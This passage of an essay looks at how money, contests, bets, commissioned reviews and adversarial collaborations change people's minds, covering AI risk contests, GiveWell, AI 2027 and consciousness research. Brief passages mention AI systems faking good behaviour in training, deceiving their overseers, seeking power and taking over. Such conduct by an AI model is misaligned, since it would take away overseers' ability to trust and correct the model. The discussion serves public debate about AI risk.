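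Conspiracy theories are also easier to argue against than views in the dispute over AI, because there is usually plenty of evidence against them. When the research group AI Impacts showed about 500 Americans one of eleven short arguments that AI could be dangerous, the average estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment rose by only about 1.3%. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that people found it more compelling than most of the real ones. In an earlier round of 40 people, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, but it suggests that a small change in belief after one argument may mean very little.

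An audience at Harvard changed its views more after an event of about an hour. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares present the argument of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

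The change depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so already being near 100% doesn't explain why the experts' estimates didn't rise. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that AI trained on human writing might understand human values better. Another possible explanation is that they had heard Soares's case before. But the average fall among the experts comes from just two of the ten, who each lowered their estimates by about 20 points,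 and all ten were self-described experts.

The rise among newcomers is harder to dismiss as chance, since nine of the fifteen moved up and none moved down. Social pressure could still have contributed, because they answered immediately after an hour with a speaker who thinks the danger is extreme. There was no comparison group or later survey. The audience was also unusual. Their median answer before the talk was the 40–60% range, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

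### What carries over to experts

Fox viewers who switched to CNN learned things their usual channel had left out, but people who have worked on AI risk for years have already heard most of the arguments on both sides. Hearing one again gives them little reason to revise their views. A fee is more likely to help by getting them to spend time on the details, or on evidence that has appeared since they last looked.

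Paying skeptics to keep reading could also make the group that knows the arguments less one-sided. People who find the first few arguments for AI risk unconvincing have little reason to read the next fifty, so those who know the arguments best will tend to be those who were convinced early. Skeptics who are paid to continue might still not change their minds. In a LessWrong discussion, *But have they engaged with the arguments*, a commenter called Raemon recalls holding back from fully accepting the case for AI risk. The arguments were complicated, and Raemon could imagine being convinced by clever arguments even if the conclusion were false.

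Experts probably risk more by reporting honestly than survey respondents do. In a survey, a chance at a gift card can outweigh the pleasure of cheering for a party. But an expert's name may be on their estimate, and colleagues, employers and funders may read it. Suppose publicly changing sides would give a researcher a 1% chance of losing a job worth $200,000 a year. The expected loss in the first year is $2,000, nearly six times what the average viewer earned for watching CNN for a month. Letting experts answer anonymously might encourage honesty more than raising the fee would.

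FRI paid the participants in its 2023 project by the hour, which did nothing to offset what they might lose by changing their minds in public.

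## Bounties for counterarguments and debates for stakes

A sponsor who wants to hear the best case against a belief can publish the belief with a credence and offer money to anyone whose argument changes that credence. The sponsor decides which arguments worked and pays the winners. Such a prize can attract people the sponsor has never heard of, and it can cost little if nobody sends in a good argument.

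But only the sponsor knows whether their mind has changed. Suppose an economist thinks a planned essay has a 4% chance of being good enough to persuade a fair-minded reader and, if it is, a one in four chance that the sponsor will read it, be persuaded and say so. A $500,000 prize is then worth $5,000 on average, which is poor pay for two months' work. If no entry changes the sponsor's mind, the contest alone can't show whether the belief is right, the entries were weak or the sponsor is stubborn.

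### The Future Fund's price list

The Future Fund's contest, which opened in September 2022, offered prizes for particular changes in the credences of Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund. Beckstead and colleagues noted that the rest of the team didn't necessarily share these credences.

| Claim | Stated credence | Prize of $500,000 for moving it to | Prize of $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
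| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control of it leads to extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

The $1.5 million was harder to earn by raising Beckstead's probability than by lowering it. Lowering it from 15% to 3% required evidence about six times as likely if the claim was false as if it was true, while raising it from 15% to 75% required evidence 17 times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. At 15%, Beckstead could not coherently have given himself more than a 20% chance of ever reaching 75%.

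Entrants could win smaller sums without changing his view at all. The fund offered $200,000 for an analysis good enough to become the standard reference on one of the questions, and the same amount for the standard critique of its position. It also promised $50,000 each to the three most informative entries and $15,000 each to between three and ten others, so it would pay out at least $195,000 even if nobody won a larger prize.

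Commenters on Beckstead's announcement pointed out odd incentives. An entrant who knew of strong evidence on both sides would do best to leave out the evidence for one side, because only a big shift in one direction paid. Two essays might also each move Beckstead halfway to a threshold, and the fund could then choose to split the prize. One commenter proposed paying in proportion to the evidence each entry supplied. Another replied that this would overvalue small shifts, since a shift a tenth as large changes perhaps a tenth as many funding decisions and improves each by about a tenth as much, making it worth about a hundredth as much to the funder. That is a decent defence of thresholds, though they left people with modest, sound points competing for the smaller prizes.

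A more basic complaint was that entrants didn't know what they were arguing against. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, began writing a case that the risk was higher and got stuck. He assumed Beckstead had read the same arguments and disagreed because of some other belief, but he couldn't tell which. Beckstead pointed him to Carlsmith's report on AI that seeks power, and said good reasons to change the probabilities of its premises would probably change his view. Guy Raveh, another commenter, thought it strange to spend so much on changing one person's views when an argument ought to persuade many people.

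Outsiders had other reasons to doubt that entering was worth the effort. The fund didn't plan to read every entry, and expected to rely partly on people it trusted to point out the ones that deserved attention. Its decisions were final, and it would not explain them individually. Entrants had three months, which the commenter Linch thought was enough for people who had already worked out a counterargument but too short for anyone who hadn't.

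FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote in a personal note added to the announcement that the fund now seemed very unlikely to pay the prizes. The contest never showed whether offering $1.5 million could change minds, but it did get people to write. An entrant who posts as porby reported that all the time spent on the essay would otherwise have gone to things other than AI, and that the essay would almost certainly not exist without the prize or some other payment. After seeing a later prize, porby also felt tempted to hold back information so that the eventual entry would look more original.

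### Six winners and little movement

After the Future Fund stopped its contest, Open Philanthropy offered to run another. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) said it would have a smaller prize pool and different judges. He later confirmed that work published since September 23, 2022 would be eligible, so people who had been writing for the first contest could enter the second.

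The new contest dropped the thresholds. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) asked for essays on one of two questions: how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe was if AGI arrived by 2070. Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, judges gave each essay up to ten points for changing their beliefs, weighted at 67%, and up to ten for clarifying the concepts, weighted at 33%. An essay that changed no judge's beliefs could therefore still score 3.3 out of 10. One or two judges screened all the entries, further judges picked at least 24 finalists, and up to eight chose the winners.

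Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants couldn't tailor their essays to one person's beliefs. This also made it hard for entrants to know whether to argue for higher or lower probabilities. The judges' credences in AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, and their credences in catastrophe varied even more widely. A good case for a 15% risk of catastrophe would give a judge at 50% reason to lower their estimate and a judge at 5% reason to raise it.

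The contest drew 135 entries. Two won $50,000 each, two won $37,500 each and two won $25,000 each. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for an argument from interest rates. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be far richer or dead in twenty years. If investors thought AI would soon bring either outcome, they would save less and borrow more, and inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates would be high. They weren't high, so either AGI was not close or many investors were wrong.

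Some readers of Schukraft's results post couldn't see what the judges had learned from the essay. Daniel Eth thought it was obvious, even without looking at interest rates, that markets weren't expecting AGI. Matthew Barnett agreed about the markets but doubted the mechanism, because news of AGI might make people more eager to invest, and a larger supply of savings would push rates down. Ted Sanders, who had entered the contest himself, defended the essay, arguing that investors have strong reasons to get such things right, so their indifference is at least some evidence.

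Quintin Pope won the other first prize for an essay on the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities could suddenly outgrow the methods that keep it safe. People who expect this often cite human evolution, since our ancestors' abilities grew rapidly in a short time. Pope argued that this happened because humans began passing on large amounts of knowledge, whereas each earlier generation had to learn almost everything again. He argued that AI developers have no comparable waste of learning to eliminate. A commenter, Max H, replied that the worry concerns systems at or above human level, which might deceive the people overseeing them whether or not their abilities had grown suddenly.

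David Wheaton won a second prize for estimating a less than 1% chance that an AI system would by default learn to fake good behaviour in training. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other for estimating the risk of an AI takeover from the frequency of comparable events. Michael Cohen won a third prize for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

Alex Bates won the last prize for an essay that combined many people's estimates of each step towards a catastrophe. The result depended heavily on how he averaged them. Suppose nine people put a risk at 10% and a tenth puts it at 0.001%. The ordinary average is 9%. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root. That gives about 4%. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should have been the ordinary average of Bates's data, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric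 mean because it has performed better in forecasting complex events, and said the worse mistake was to treat the steps as independent. If the same people are pessimistic about every step, averaging each step separately and then multiplying hides how worried they are.

When Chris Leong asked how much the essays had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that, taken together, they hadn't changed even the judges' views "a ton". He also warned against treating Open Philanthropy as having a single view. He wasn't surprised that the winners were more skeptical of AI risk than his colleagues, since the contest had asked for challenges. In a few cases, the judges had given prizes to essays that argued clearly, even though they still rejected the conclusions. Schukraft called FRI's forecasting tournament, rather than any of the essays, the "best recent challenge to our AI worldview".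 The tournament received its $75,000 outside the contest.

The $225,000 bought six essays that several people at a large funder read closely. But Schukraft's announcement gave no probabilities from before and after the judging, so readers can't tell whether any judge went from, say, 30% to 25%. Asking each judge to write down a probability before and after reading each finalist would have taken almost no effort.

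### Who should judge

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticised work on AI risk, asked Open Philanthropy before the deadline to bring in outside judges. He said a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put at most one or two of its own people on the panel and fill the rest with established experts. He thought a like-minded group judging challenges to its own views would probably confirm them.

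Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink, and conceded that his colleagues might miss an excellent point if it came from someone who wrote and argued in an unfamiliar way. But the contest was meant to update Open Philanthropy's thinking, and outside judges would find it harder to represent that thinking. A commenter called Larks gave the example of a social conservative joining the panel. If an essay won by appealing to her, Open Philanthropy would have paid for an argument it didn't find convincing.

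Schukraft and Larks are right that an outsider can't report whether an insider has changed their mind. But Thorstad objects that the insider's report is a weak test of the argument, and the replies don't answer this. The Future Fund's second jury of superforecasters could have recommended at least $200,000 for an essay that persuaded them but not the fund. Each such award would have shown the fund that people with less invested in the subject were convinced by an argument that didn't convince its own staff, which would have been worth knowing even if the staff were right.

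### Commissioned critics

A funder can also approach specific critics. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the 2021 report in which Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith had broken the claim into six premises, each assuming the ones before it, and multiplied their probabilities (65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%) to get about 5%. Reviewers could put their own numbers on the same premises. Thorstad, one of the reviewers, gave an estimate well below a thousandth of 1%. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave 65%, and Nate Soares gave more than 75%.

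Multiplying the probabilities accounts for some of this spread. Someone who gives each of the six premises 90% arrives at 53%, while someone who gives each 20% arrives at 0.006%. But the format at least shows which premises two people disagree on, which Habryka couldn't learn from Beckstead's single figure.

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%. The reasoning he later published was about how frightened he expected to be once dangerous systems existed, so the reviews were not obviously the cause. They might even seem to have been a reason to lower his estimate, since most of the reviewers were below 10%. Beckstead, who had also read the reviews, called them helpful to varying degrees but said that none would have won a large prize.

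Open Philanthropy's other commissioned reviews had a similar reception. Tom Davidson, a researcher there, wrote one report on when AGI might arrive and another on whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. The blogger nostalgebraist discussed the reviews in a comment on Beckstead and colleagues' announcement. Of the three academic economists who read the final version of the growth report, Ben Jones called such growth very unlikely and Dietrich Vollrath put the chance at "Like 0% low". Yet Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, wrote that his broader view of AI's importance had held up through all the reviews and that he now believed it more strongly. Nostalgebraist concluded that experts would be more willing to enter a contest if they could see one case where a critical review had changed a funder's mind.

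Davidson replied that he had answered every review in writing, and that several were more positive than nostalgebraist implied. Jones, for instance, had praised the report as balanced and clear. Davidson thought the reviews had ruled out the possibility that he was missing something big, and that he understood the reasons for the remaining disagreement.

Surviving criticism can reasonably make someone more confident only if harsher criticism would have made them less confident. Before commissioning the reviews, Karnofsky could have listed which responses would count against his view. It's hard to see why that list wouldn't include two out of three economists rejecting a central claim.

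### Errors that a critic can fix

A judge has less discretion when the belief is the output of a spreadsheet or a program. If a critic finds an error in a formula, anyone can correct it and see how much the answer changes.

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, publishes the calculations behind its estimates of how much good each dollar does. In September 2022 it offered prizes for critiques of those calculations. It received 49 entries and gave every entrant a prize, awarding two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000 and 39 participation prizes of $500. It also gave $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group whose earlier critique had inspired the contest. The awards totalled $119,500, about half of what Open Philanthropy paid.

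The Happier Lives Institute examined deworming, a cheap treatment for children that may raise their incomes as adults. GiveWell had assumed that the rise in income stayed constant. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022*, letting the benefit fade would reduce the total by 60%. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, and thought that a correction of this size would have affected $2 million to $8 million of past funding, at least 100 times what it paid for the critique.

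Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, who shared first place, proposed six changes to GiveWell's estimate for a programme that treats drinking water with chlorine. GiveWell rejected one, which was to include a trial whose results it found implausible. It agreed that another probably corrected a calculation error, and it expected to change its estimate by 5% to 10% overall.

Noah Haber, the other first-prize winner, argued that GiveWell tended to favour programmes it knew less about. Suppose one programme is worth 10 units per dollar and GiveWell's estimate of it is exact. Another is worth 8, but the evidence is so poor that the estimate is equally likely to be 3 or 13. A funder who always picks the higher estimate will choose the worse programme half the time. Haber proposed calculating the full range of uncertainty and using it to decide which programmes to fund. GiveWell praised the argument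 but later chose to keep marking down doubtful inputs one by one instead.

GiveWell's researchers identified 100 separate suggestions in the entries and tracked what they planned to do about each. They expected some money to shift between programmes but didn't expect any charity to join or leave the recommended list. Bigger changes were unlikely because the contest accepted only critiques of GiveWell's existing calculations. Isabel Arjmand of GiveWell explained that it was limited this way because staff could assess such critiques fairly easily and use them in decisions due at the end of the year. Anyone who thought GiveWell should instead compare charities by how satisfied people say they are with their lives had to argue for that outside the contest.

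The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs, has paid for corrections to a forecast about AI. It published the forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people. On its *About Us* page, the project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

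Critics concentrated on the model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's programming much faster and more cheaply than its engineers. One version started from the length of task that AI systems could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It used a length of 15 minutes in early 2025, doubling every four and a half months. In some simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and even infinitely many of them add up to only 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1). On that curve, AI can complete tasks of any length in less than four years, however short the tasks it could complete at the start.

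Peter Johnson, a reader, tested this by changing the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved back to 2035. He said that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The authors replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* round-up of reactions. They said they had built the curve quickly and roughly and never intended it for such starting points, but they still thought accelerating progress was a real possibility.

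In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a critique almost as long as the documentation it criticised. titotal objected that the authors had treated the 10% as certain, though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model, and showed that one of their arguments for acceleration counted against it. The authors had noted that companies used to wait longer between finishing an AI model and releasing it. If so, the early models were older than their release dates suggest, which means the same progress took longer and the true trend is slower. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, agreed to remove the argument.

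The project paid titotal $500. In their first reply, the authors said the criticisms weren't strong enough to move their overall median significantly, but they later added a note saying that a significant shift now seemed plausible. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing everything titotal and Johnson had found moved the median in this version of the model, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The authors still disagreed with most of titotal's criticisms and had always relied more on a second version, which the problem with the curve affected much less.

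Two unpaid readers shifted a prominent forecast by 27 months, and one of them received about as much as a day's consulting might earn. This is the clearest numerical change from any of these bounties, but it is a change in a model's output. Kokotajlo's own median also moved, from 2027 to 2028, and Zvi's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes that to events since publication. The AI Futures Project released a replacement model at the end of 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", announced a further revision in April 2026.

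### Stakes and outside judges

The AI Futures Project also invited skeptics to bet, which means neither side decides who was right. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with the software executive Guillermo Rauch as judge. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate by April 2028 than a scenario Kokotajlo had written in 2021. Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right.

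Bets reveal only limited information about the bettors' beliefs. If Kulveit cares only about the money, his credence in winning must be at least 89% (800 ÷ 900), while the project's credence in beating him need only be above 11%, so the two could nearly agree and still both like the bet. One member of the project didn't think even the 11% was justified, and complained in the round-up that "we're basically giving money away to Jan". The project also found that most of the bets people offered depended on whether AI would rapidly improve itself in 2027 or 2028, so it asked for bets on what would happen if AI did, since those might bring out other disagreements.

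Rootclaim, an organisation that uses probability calculations to investigate disputed events, has staked much more. Its founder, Saar Wilf, offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusion that COVID-19 had probably escaped from a laboratory. Peter Miller, who wasn't a virologist but had studied the evidence closely, accepted and argued that the virus had passed to people from animals. They agreed on two judges, the microbiologist Will Van Treuren and the applied mathematician Eric Stansifer. Over the winter of 2023–24 they debated by video in three sessions totalling about fifteen hours, covering the early cases around a Wuhan market, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence into a probability.

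The format avoided the main weakness of the essay contests, because neither debater could keep the money by refusing to be persuaded. It also gave both of them a strong reason to prepare and to look for flaws in the other's case. But a debater who honestly changed their mind and conceded halfway through would have lost $100,000, so only the judges and the audience were free to be persuaded by either side.

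Both judges decided for Miller. Wilf lost the money but did not change his mind. He blamed the result on the format and on how the judges had weighed the probabilities, and Rootclaim continued to maintain that a laboratory leak was the more likely origin.

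## Adversarial collaboration in science

Wilf and Miller argued over evidence that others had already collected. Scientists who disagree can instead set up an adversarial collaboration to collect new evidence and publish the findings under both sides' names.

Scientists usually handle disagreements without working together. In a debate, each side picks its own evidence and tries to win over an audience. A peer reviewer normally sees a study only once the data are in, when it is too late to change the experiment. In a comment-and-reply exchange, a critic publishes an attack on a finished paper and its authors publish a defence. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the term "adversarial collaboration", called such exchanges "angry science". In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he complains that critics tend to attack the weakest argument in a caricature of their opponent's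 position, and that hardly anyone concedes anything in reply.

### How a collaboration works

In 2001, Kahneman and two colleagues published rules for running adversarial collaborations, and later teams have added to them. The opponents begin by agreeing on a question, which is hard because they may have been using the same word for different things. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) warns that if every theory has to make a prediction about an experiment, the experiment may test claims peripheral to the theories.

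Next, the opponents write down their rival predictions. According to *Adversarial collaboration dispute protocol*, a summary of the 2001 rules, they also discuss which results would change their minds. Robinson and colleagues go further and have each theorist state how confident they are in each prediction. Suppose one theorist is 90% confident that an effect will appear, and a rival gives it 50%. If the effect appears, the result favours the first theory by only 1.8 to 1 (0.9 ÷ 0.5). If it doesn't, the result favours the rival theory by 5 to 1 (0.5 ÷ 0.1). A theorist who gives every prediction 50% can't lose by more than 2 to 1 on a single experiment, so readers should check how much each side risked.

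The two sides also choose an arbiter whom they both trust. Arbiters settle arguments about the design, record what everyone promised, and follow up with people who miss deadlines. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) includes accounts from three arbiters. Some had moved the two sides into separate email threads when people got angry, and one had analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

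Before collecting data, the team fixes its methods and analysis, usually by posting them online with a time stamp (preregistration). Otherwise a disappointed theorist could look for an analysis that favors their theory. Under the 2001 rules, both sides also agree in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment. People who get an unwelcome result tend to think of new reasons why the test was unfair, and the extra experiment lets them test those reasons.

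Finally, the opponents publish together, whatever the result, with separate discussion sections if they can't agree on what it means. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who has taken part in two of these projects, points out in The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* (2021) that when the data favour you, an adversary who helped design the experiment can't easily say you did it wrong.

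Any funding for adversarial collaborations mostly pays for staff. In *How do scientific views change?*, Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020) recommend funding junior researchers mainly to run the joint experiments. The participants also earn publications, which can influence what they are willing to sign. In the 1990s, the editor of *Psychological Science* offered to publish a joint study by Nelson Cowan and a critic, Michel Treisman. They couldn't agree on how to interpret the results, and the journal had too little space for two proper discussions, so they compromised on the wording. Cowan and colleagues admit that the reward of a prestigious publication made it easier to compromise, so the agreed wording doesn't show that either man changed his mind.

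### Three disputes

The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. Erez's experiments suggested that they do, while Latham's found that assigned goals work about as well. In 1988 they published four experiments that they had designed together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator. Much of the conflict came from how the experimenters had assigned the goals. Erez's had simply told people what to achieve, while Latham's had also given them a reason. When people were given a reason, those with assigned goals did about as well as those who had helped to choose theirs. The original experiments were sound, but both researchers had described their results too broadly.

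Kahneman's dispute with Ralph Hertwig ended less neatly. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman called Linda and asked people which of two statements was more probable: that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Many chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman thought they were making a basic error of logic, while Hertwig thought they were reading the statements differently from how the experimenters meant them. For example, "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group.

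Barbara Mellers served as arbiter, and the team ran three experiments, including a follow-up designed by each side. Kahneman recalls that the work was sometimes unpleasant because both men wanted to win and neither entirely trusted the other. At the end they listed what they agreed on and wrote separate discussions of the rest. They had come to respect each other and reported that the process made both sides more aware of the limits of their claims. But they still disagreed about why people get the Linda question wrong.

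Kahneman's last well-known collaboration, published in 2023 with Matthew Killingsworth and Mellers, came much closer to resolving a disagreement. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth later used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 working Americans at random moments how they felt, and found that average happiness kept rising well beyond that income.

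Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, looking separately at happier and unhappier people. Among roughly the least happy fifth, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among everyone else it kept rising, and in the happiest group it rose faster at high incomes. Killingsworth had missed the levelling off because he had averaged everyone together. The 2010 survey used by Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and most people gave cheerful answers, so it could distinguish miserable people from contented ones but not contented people from delighted ones. Kahneman had now co-written a paper explaining how his own famous result had misled people. He and Deaton had really measured unhappiness, and the paper suggested that they might have reached the right conclusion if they had called it that.

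The disputes over goals and income were resolved because the opponents had unknowingly measured different things, and once they compared methods they could explain both results. Kahneman and Hertwig already agreed that people give the wrong answer to the Linda problem but disagreed about why, and three more experiments did not rule out either explanation.

### Testing two theories of consciousness

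The Templeton World Charity Foundation has paid for adversarial collaborations on a much larger scale. Kahneman put the budget for five projects on consciousness at $20 million. The best known, Cogitate, tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience.

Global neuronal workspace theory, whose leading advocate is Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to the broadcast. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and that the network responsible is probably at the back of the brain. The mathematics behind either theory is hard to test, so the project tested their claims about where and when brain activity should occur.

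Proponents of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory co-authored *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) before the team announced any results. They helped choose the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing, but neutral laboratories collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 256 people, of whom 120 lay in a brain scanner, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes already implanted in their skulls. All of them viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for between half a second and a second and a half.

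| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas hold information about what a person sees? | Predicted that the prefrontal cortex would. It distinguished faces from objects, but there was little or no sign of which way a face was turned. | Predicted that the back of the brain would hold the most, and that adding prefrontal data would not help. Adding it did not help. |
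| What happens while an image stays on the screen? | Predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appears and another when it vanishes. Only the first occurred. | Predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the image lasts. This occurred, though at only 25 of 657 electrodes. |
| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted a brief link between the prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise faces or objects. The agreed measure did not support this, but an exploratory one did. | Predicted a lasting link within the back of the brain. Neither measure found one. |

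The missing second burst was the most serious problem for workspace theory. When an image gives way to a blank screen, the person's experience clearly changes, so under the theory the brain should broadcast an update. Poor equipment probably doesn't explain the missing burst, because the same electrodes recorded strong prefrontal responses when images appeared, and electrodes in visual areas picked up responses when the images vanished.

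The most serious problem for integrated information theory was the lack of a lasting link, because according to the theory, the connections within a network help determine what a person experiences. Its proponents have a better excuse, though, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for this test, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and let each side give its own interpretation. Tononi's side accepted that the results did not support the prediction about synchronisation, but concluded that they supported the theory's overall claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. The workspace theorists also published their own interpretation, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes, and pointed to the burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared.

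Lucia Melloni, one of the project's leaders, told the funder that the adversaries agree beforehand to be willing to change their minds. In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How adversarial collaboration makes better science better scientists*, she then wonders whether people can. Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on this commitment. He was largely right, though the project had also left them room to do so. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could change the part of the brain involved after a failed prediction and keep the underlying theory.

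In 2023 the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, conceded a bet he had made with the philosopher David Chalmers. Koch had wagered a case of wine in 1998 that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* cites the Cogitate results as support for the decision to concede. But the bet was about the field's progress, so Koch could concede it without giving up the theory. Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache are among the scientists behind Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which describes tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

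### Whether the adversaries change their minds

Isch and colleagues contacted 87 researchers from 18 adversarial collaborations and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 of them. Ten (about 34%) described some change of belief, seven (24%) described none, and twelve (41%) said it was complicated.

The survey asked, "Did either of you shift your priors", so the 34% may include people who had not changed their own minds but thought the other side had. Five respondents complained that their adversary had not moved far enough, and nobody said that the results had favoured their adversary. Unless every project ended in a draw, some of the people whose theory did worse either didn't reply or didn't think they had lost.

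Both explanations are plausible. Everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, and nobody who had abandoned one replied. Researchers who suspect that their theory is weak may also avoid these projects. However, one arbiter of several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not warranted it, because both sides had usually been exaggerating. Respondents described their beliefs from memory, sometimes many years later, and Isch and colleagues recommend that future studies survey people before and after a collaboration. They searched for projects in spring 2022, so they missed the paper in which Kahneman and Killingsworth each explained what they had got wrong.

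Cowan and colleagues describe one project in which three laboratories with different theories of working memory (the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once) spent several years running experiments together. In one experiment, people saw a few letters, did simple sums for ten seconds, and then tried to recall the letters. The researchers first adjusted both tasks so that each person got about 80% right when doing either one alone.

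Robert Logie's theory holds that memory and arithmetic use separate systems in the brain, which implied that people should do both tasks together about as well as either one alone. The other two theories, from Cowan and from Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos, say the tasks compete for attention, so both should suffer. Memory for the letters did suffer, but the arithmetic hardly did. The results of a second experiment, with people aged 18 to 81, didn't fully match any of the theories either. Older people lost more from combining the tasks, which only Cowan had predicted, but they were as good as younger people at prioritizing one task over the other, which Cowan had not predicted.

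The researchers still describe their differences as "rather entrenched", but they think the details of their theories have moved closer together because each now has to explain the same data. They also suspect that any one of the laboratories, working alone, would have presented the same results as confirmation of its own theory. Logie (2023), in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, suggests that some of the rival theories may address different levels of explanation. Supporters of a theory close to Logie's argue in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* that most rival accounts share its core features and differ mainly in detail and emphasis. Their argument may reflect real convergence, or only a tendency to see rival accounts as versions of their own.

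Kahneman said in the 2022 lecture that "people don't change their minds", at least about anything that matters. He had first noticed this about forty years earlier, when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, and she would agree beforehand that a certain result would contradict her theory. When that result came in, she would find a convincing reason within minutes why it didn't. When she designed a test of his view, he also found a reason why the result didn't contradict it.

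He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seem so much cleverer when explaining away a result than when predicting it. He thought they did it in good faith. Before an experiment, a theorist would have to think of an extra assumption that could save the theory from a result they don't expect, and it is easier to accept the test. Afterwards, they know what the assumption has to explain. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on people stating in advance what would change their minds, because they may be sincere but wrong.

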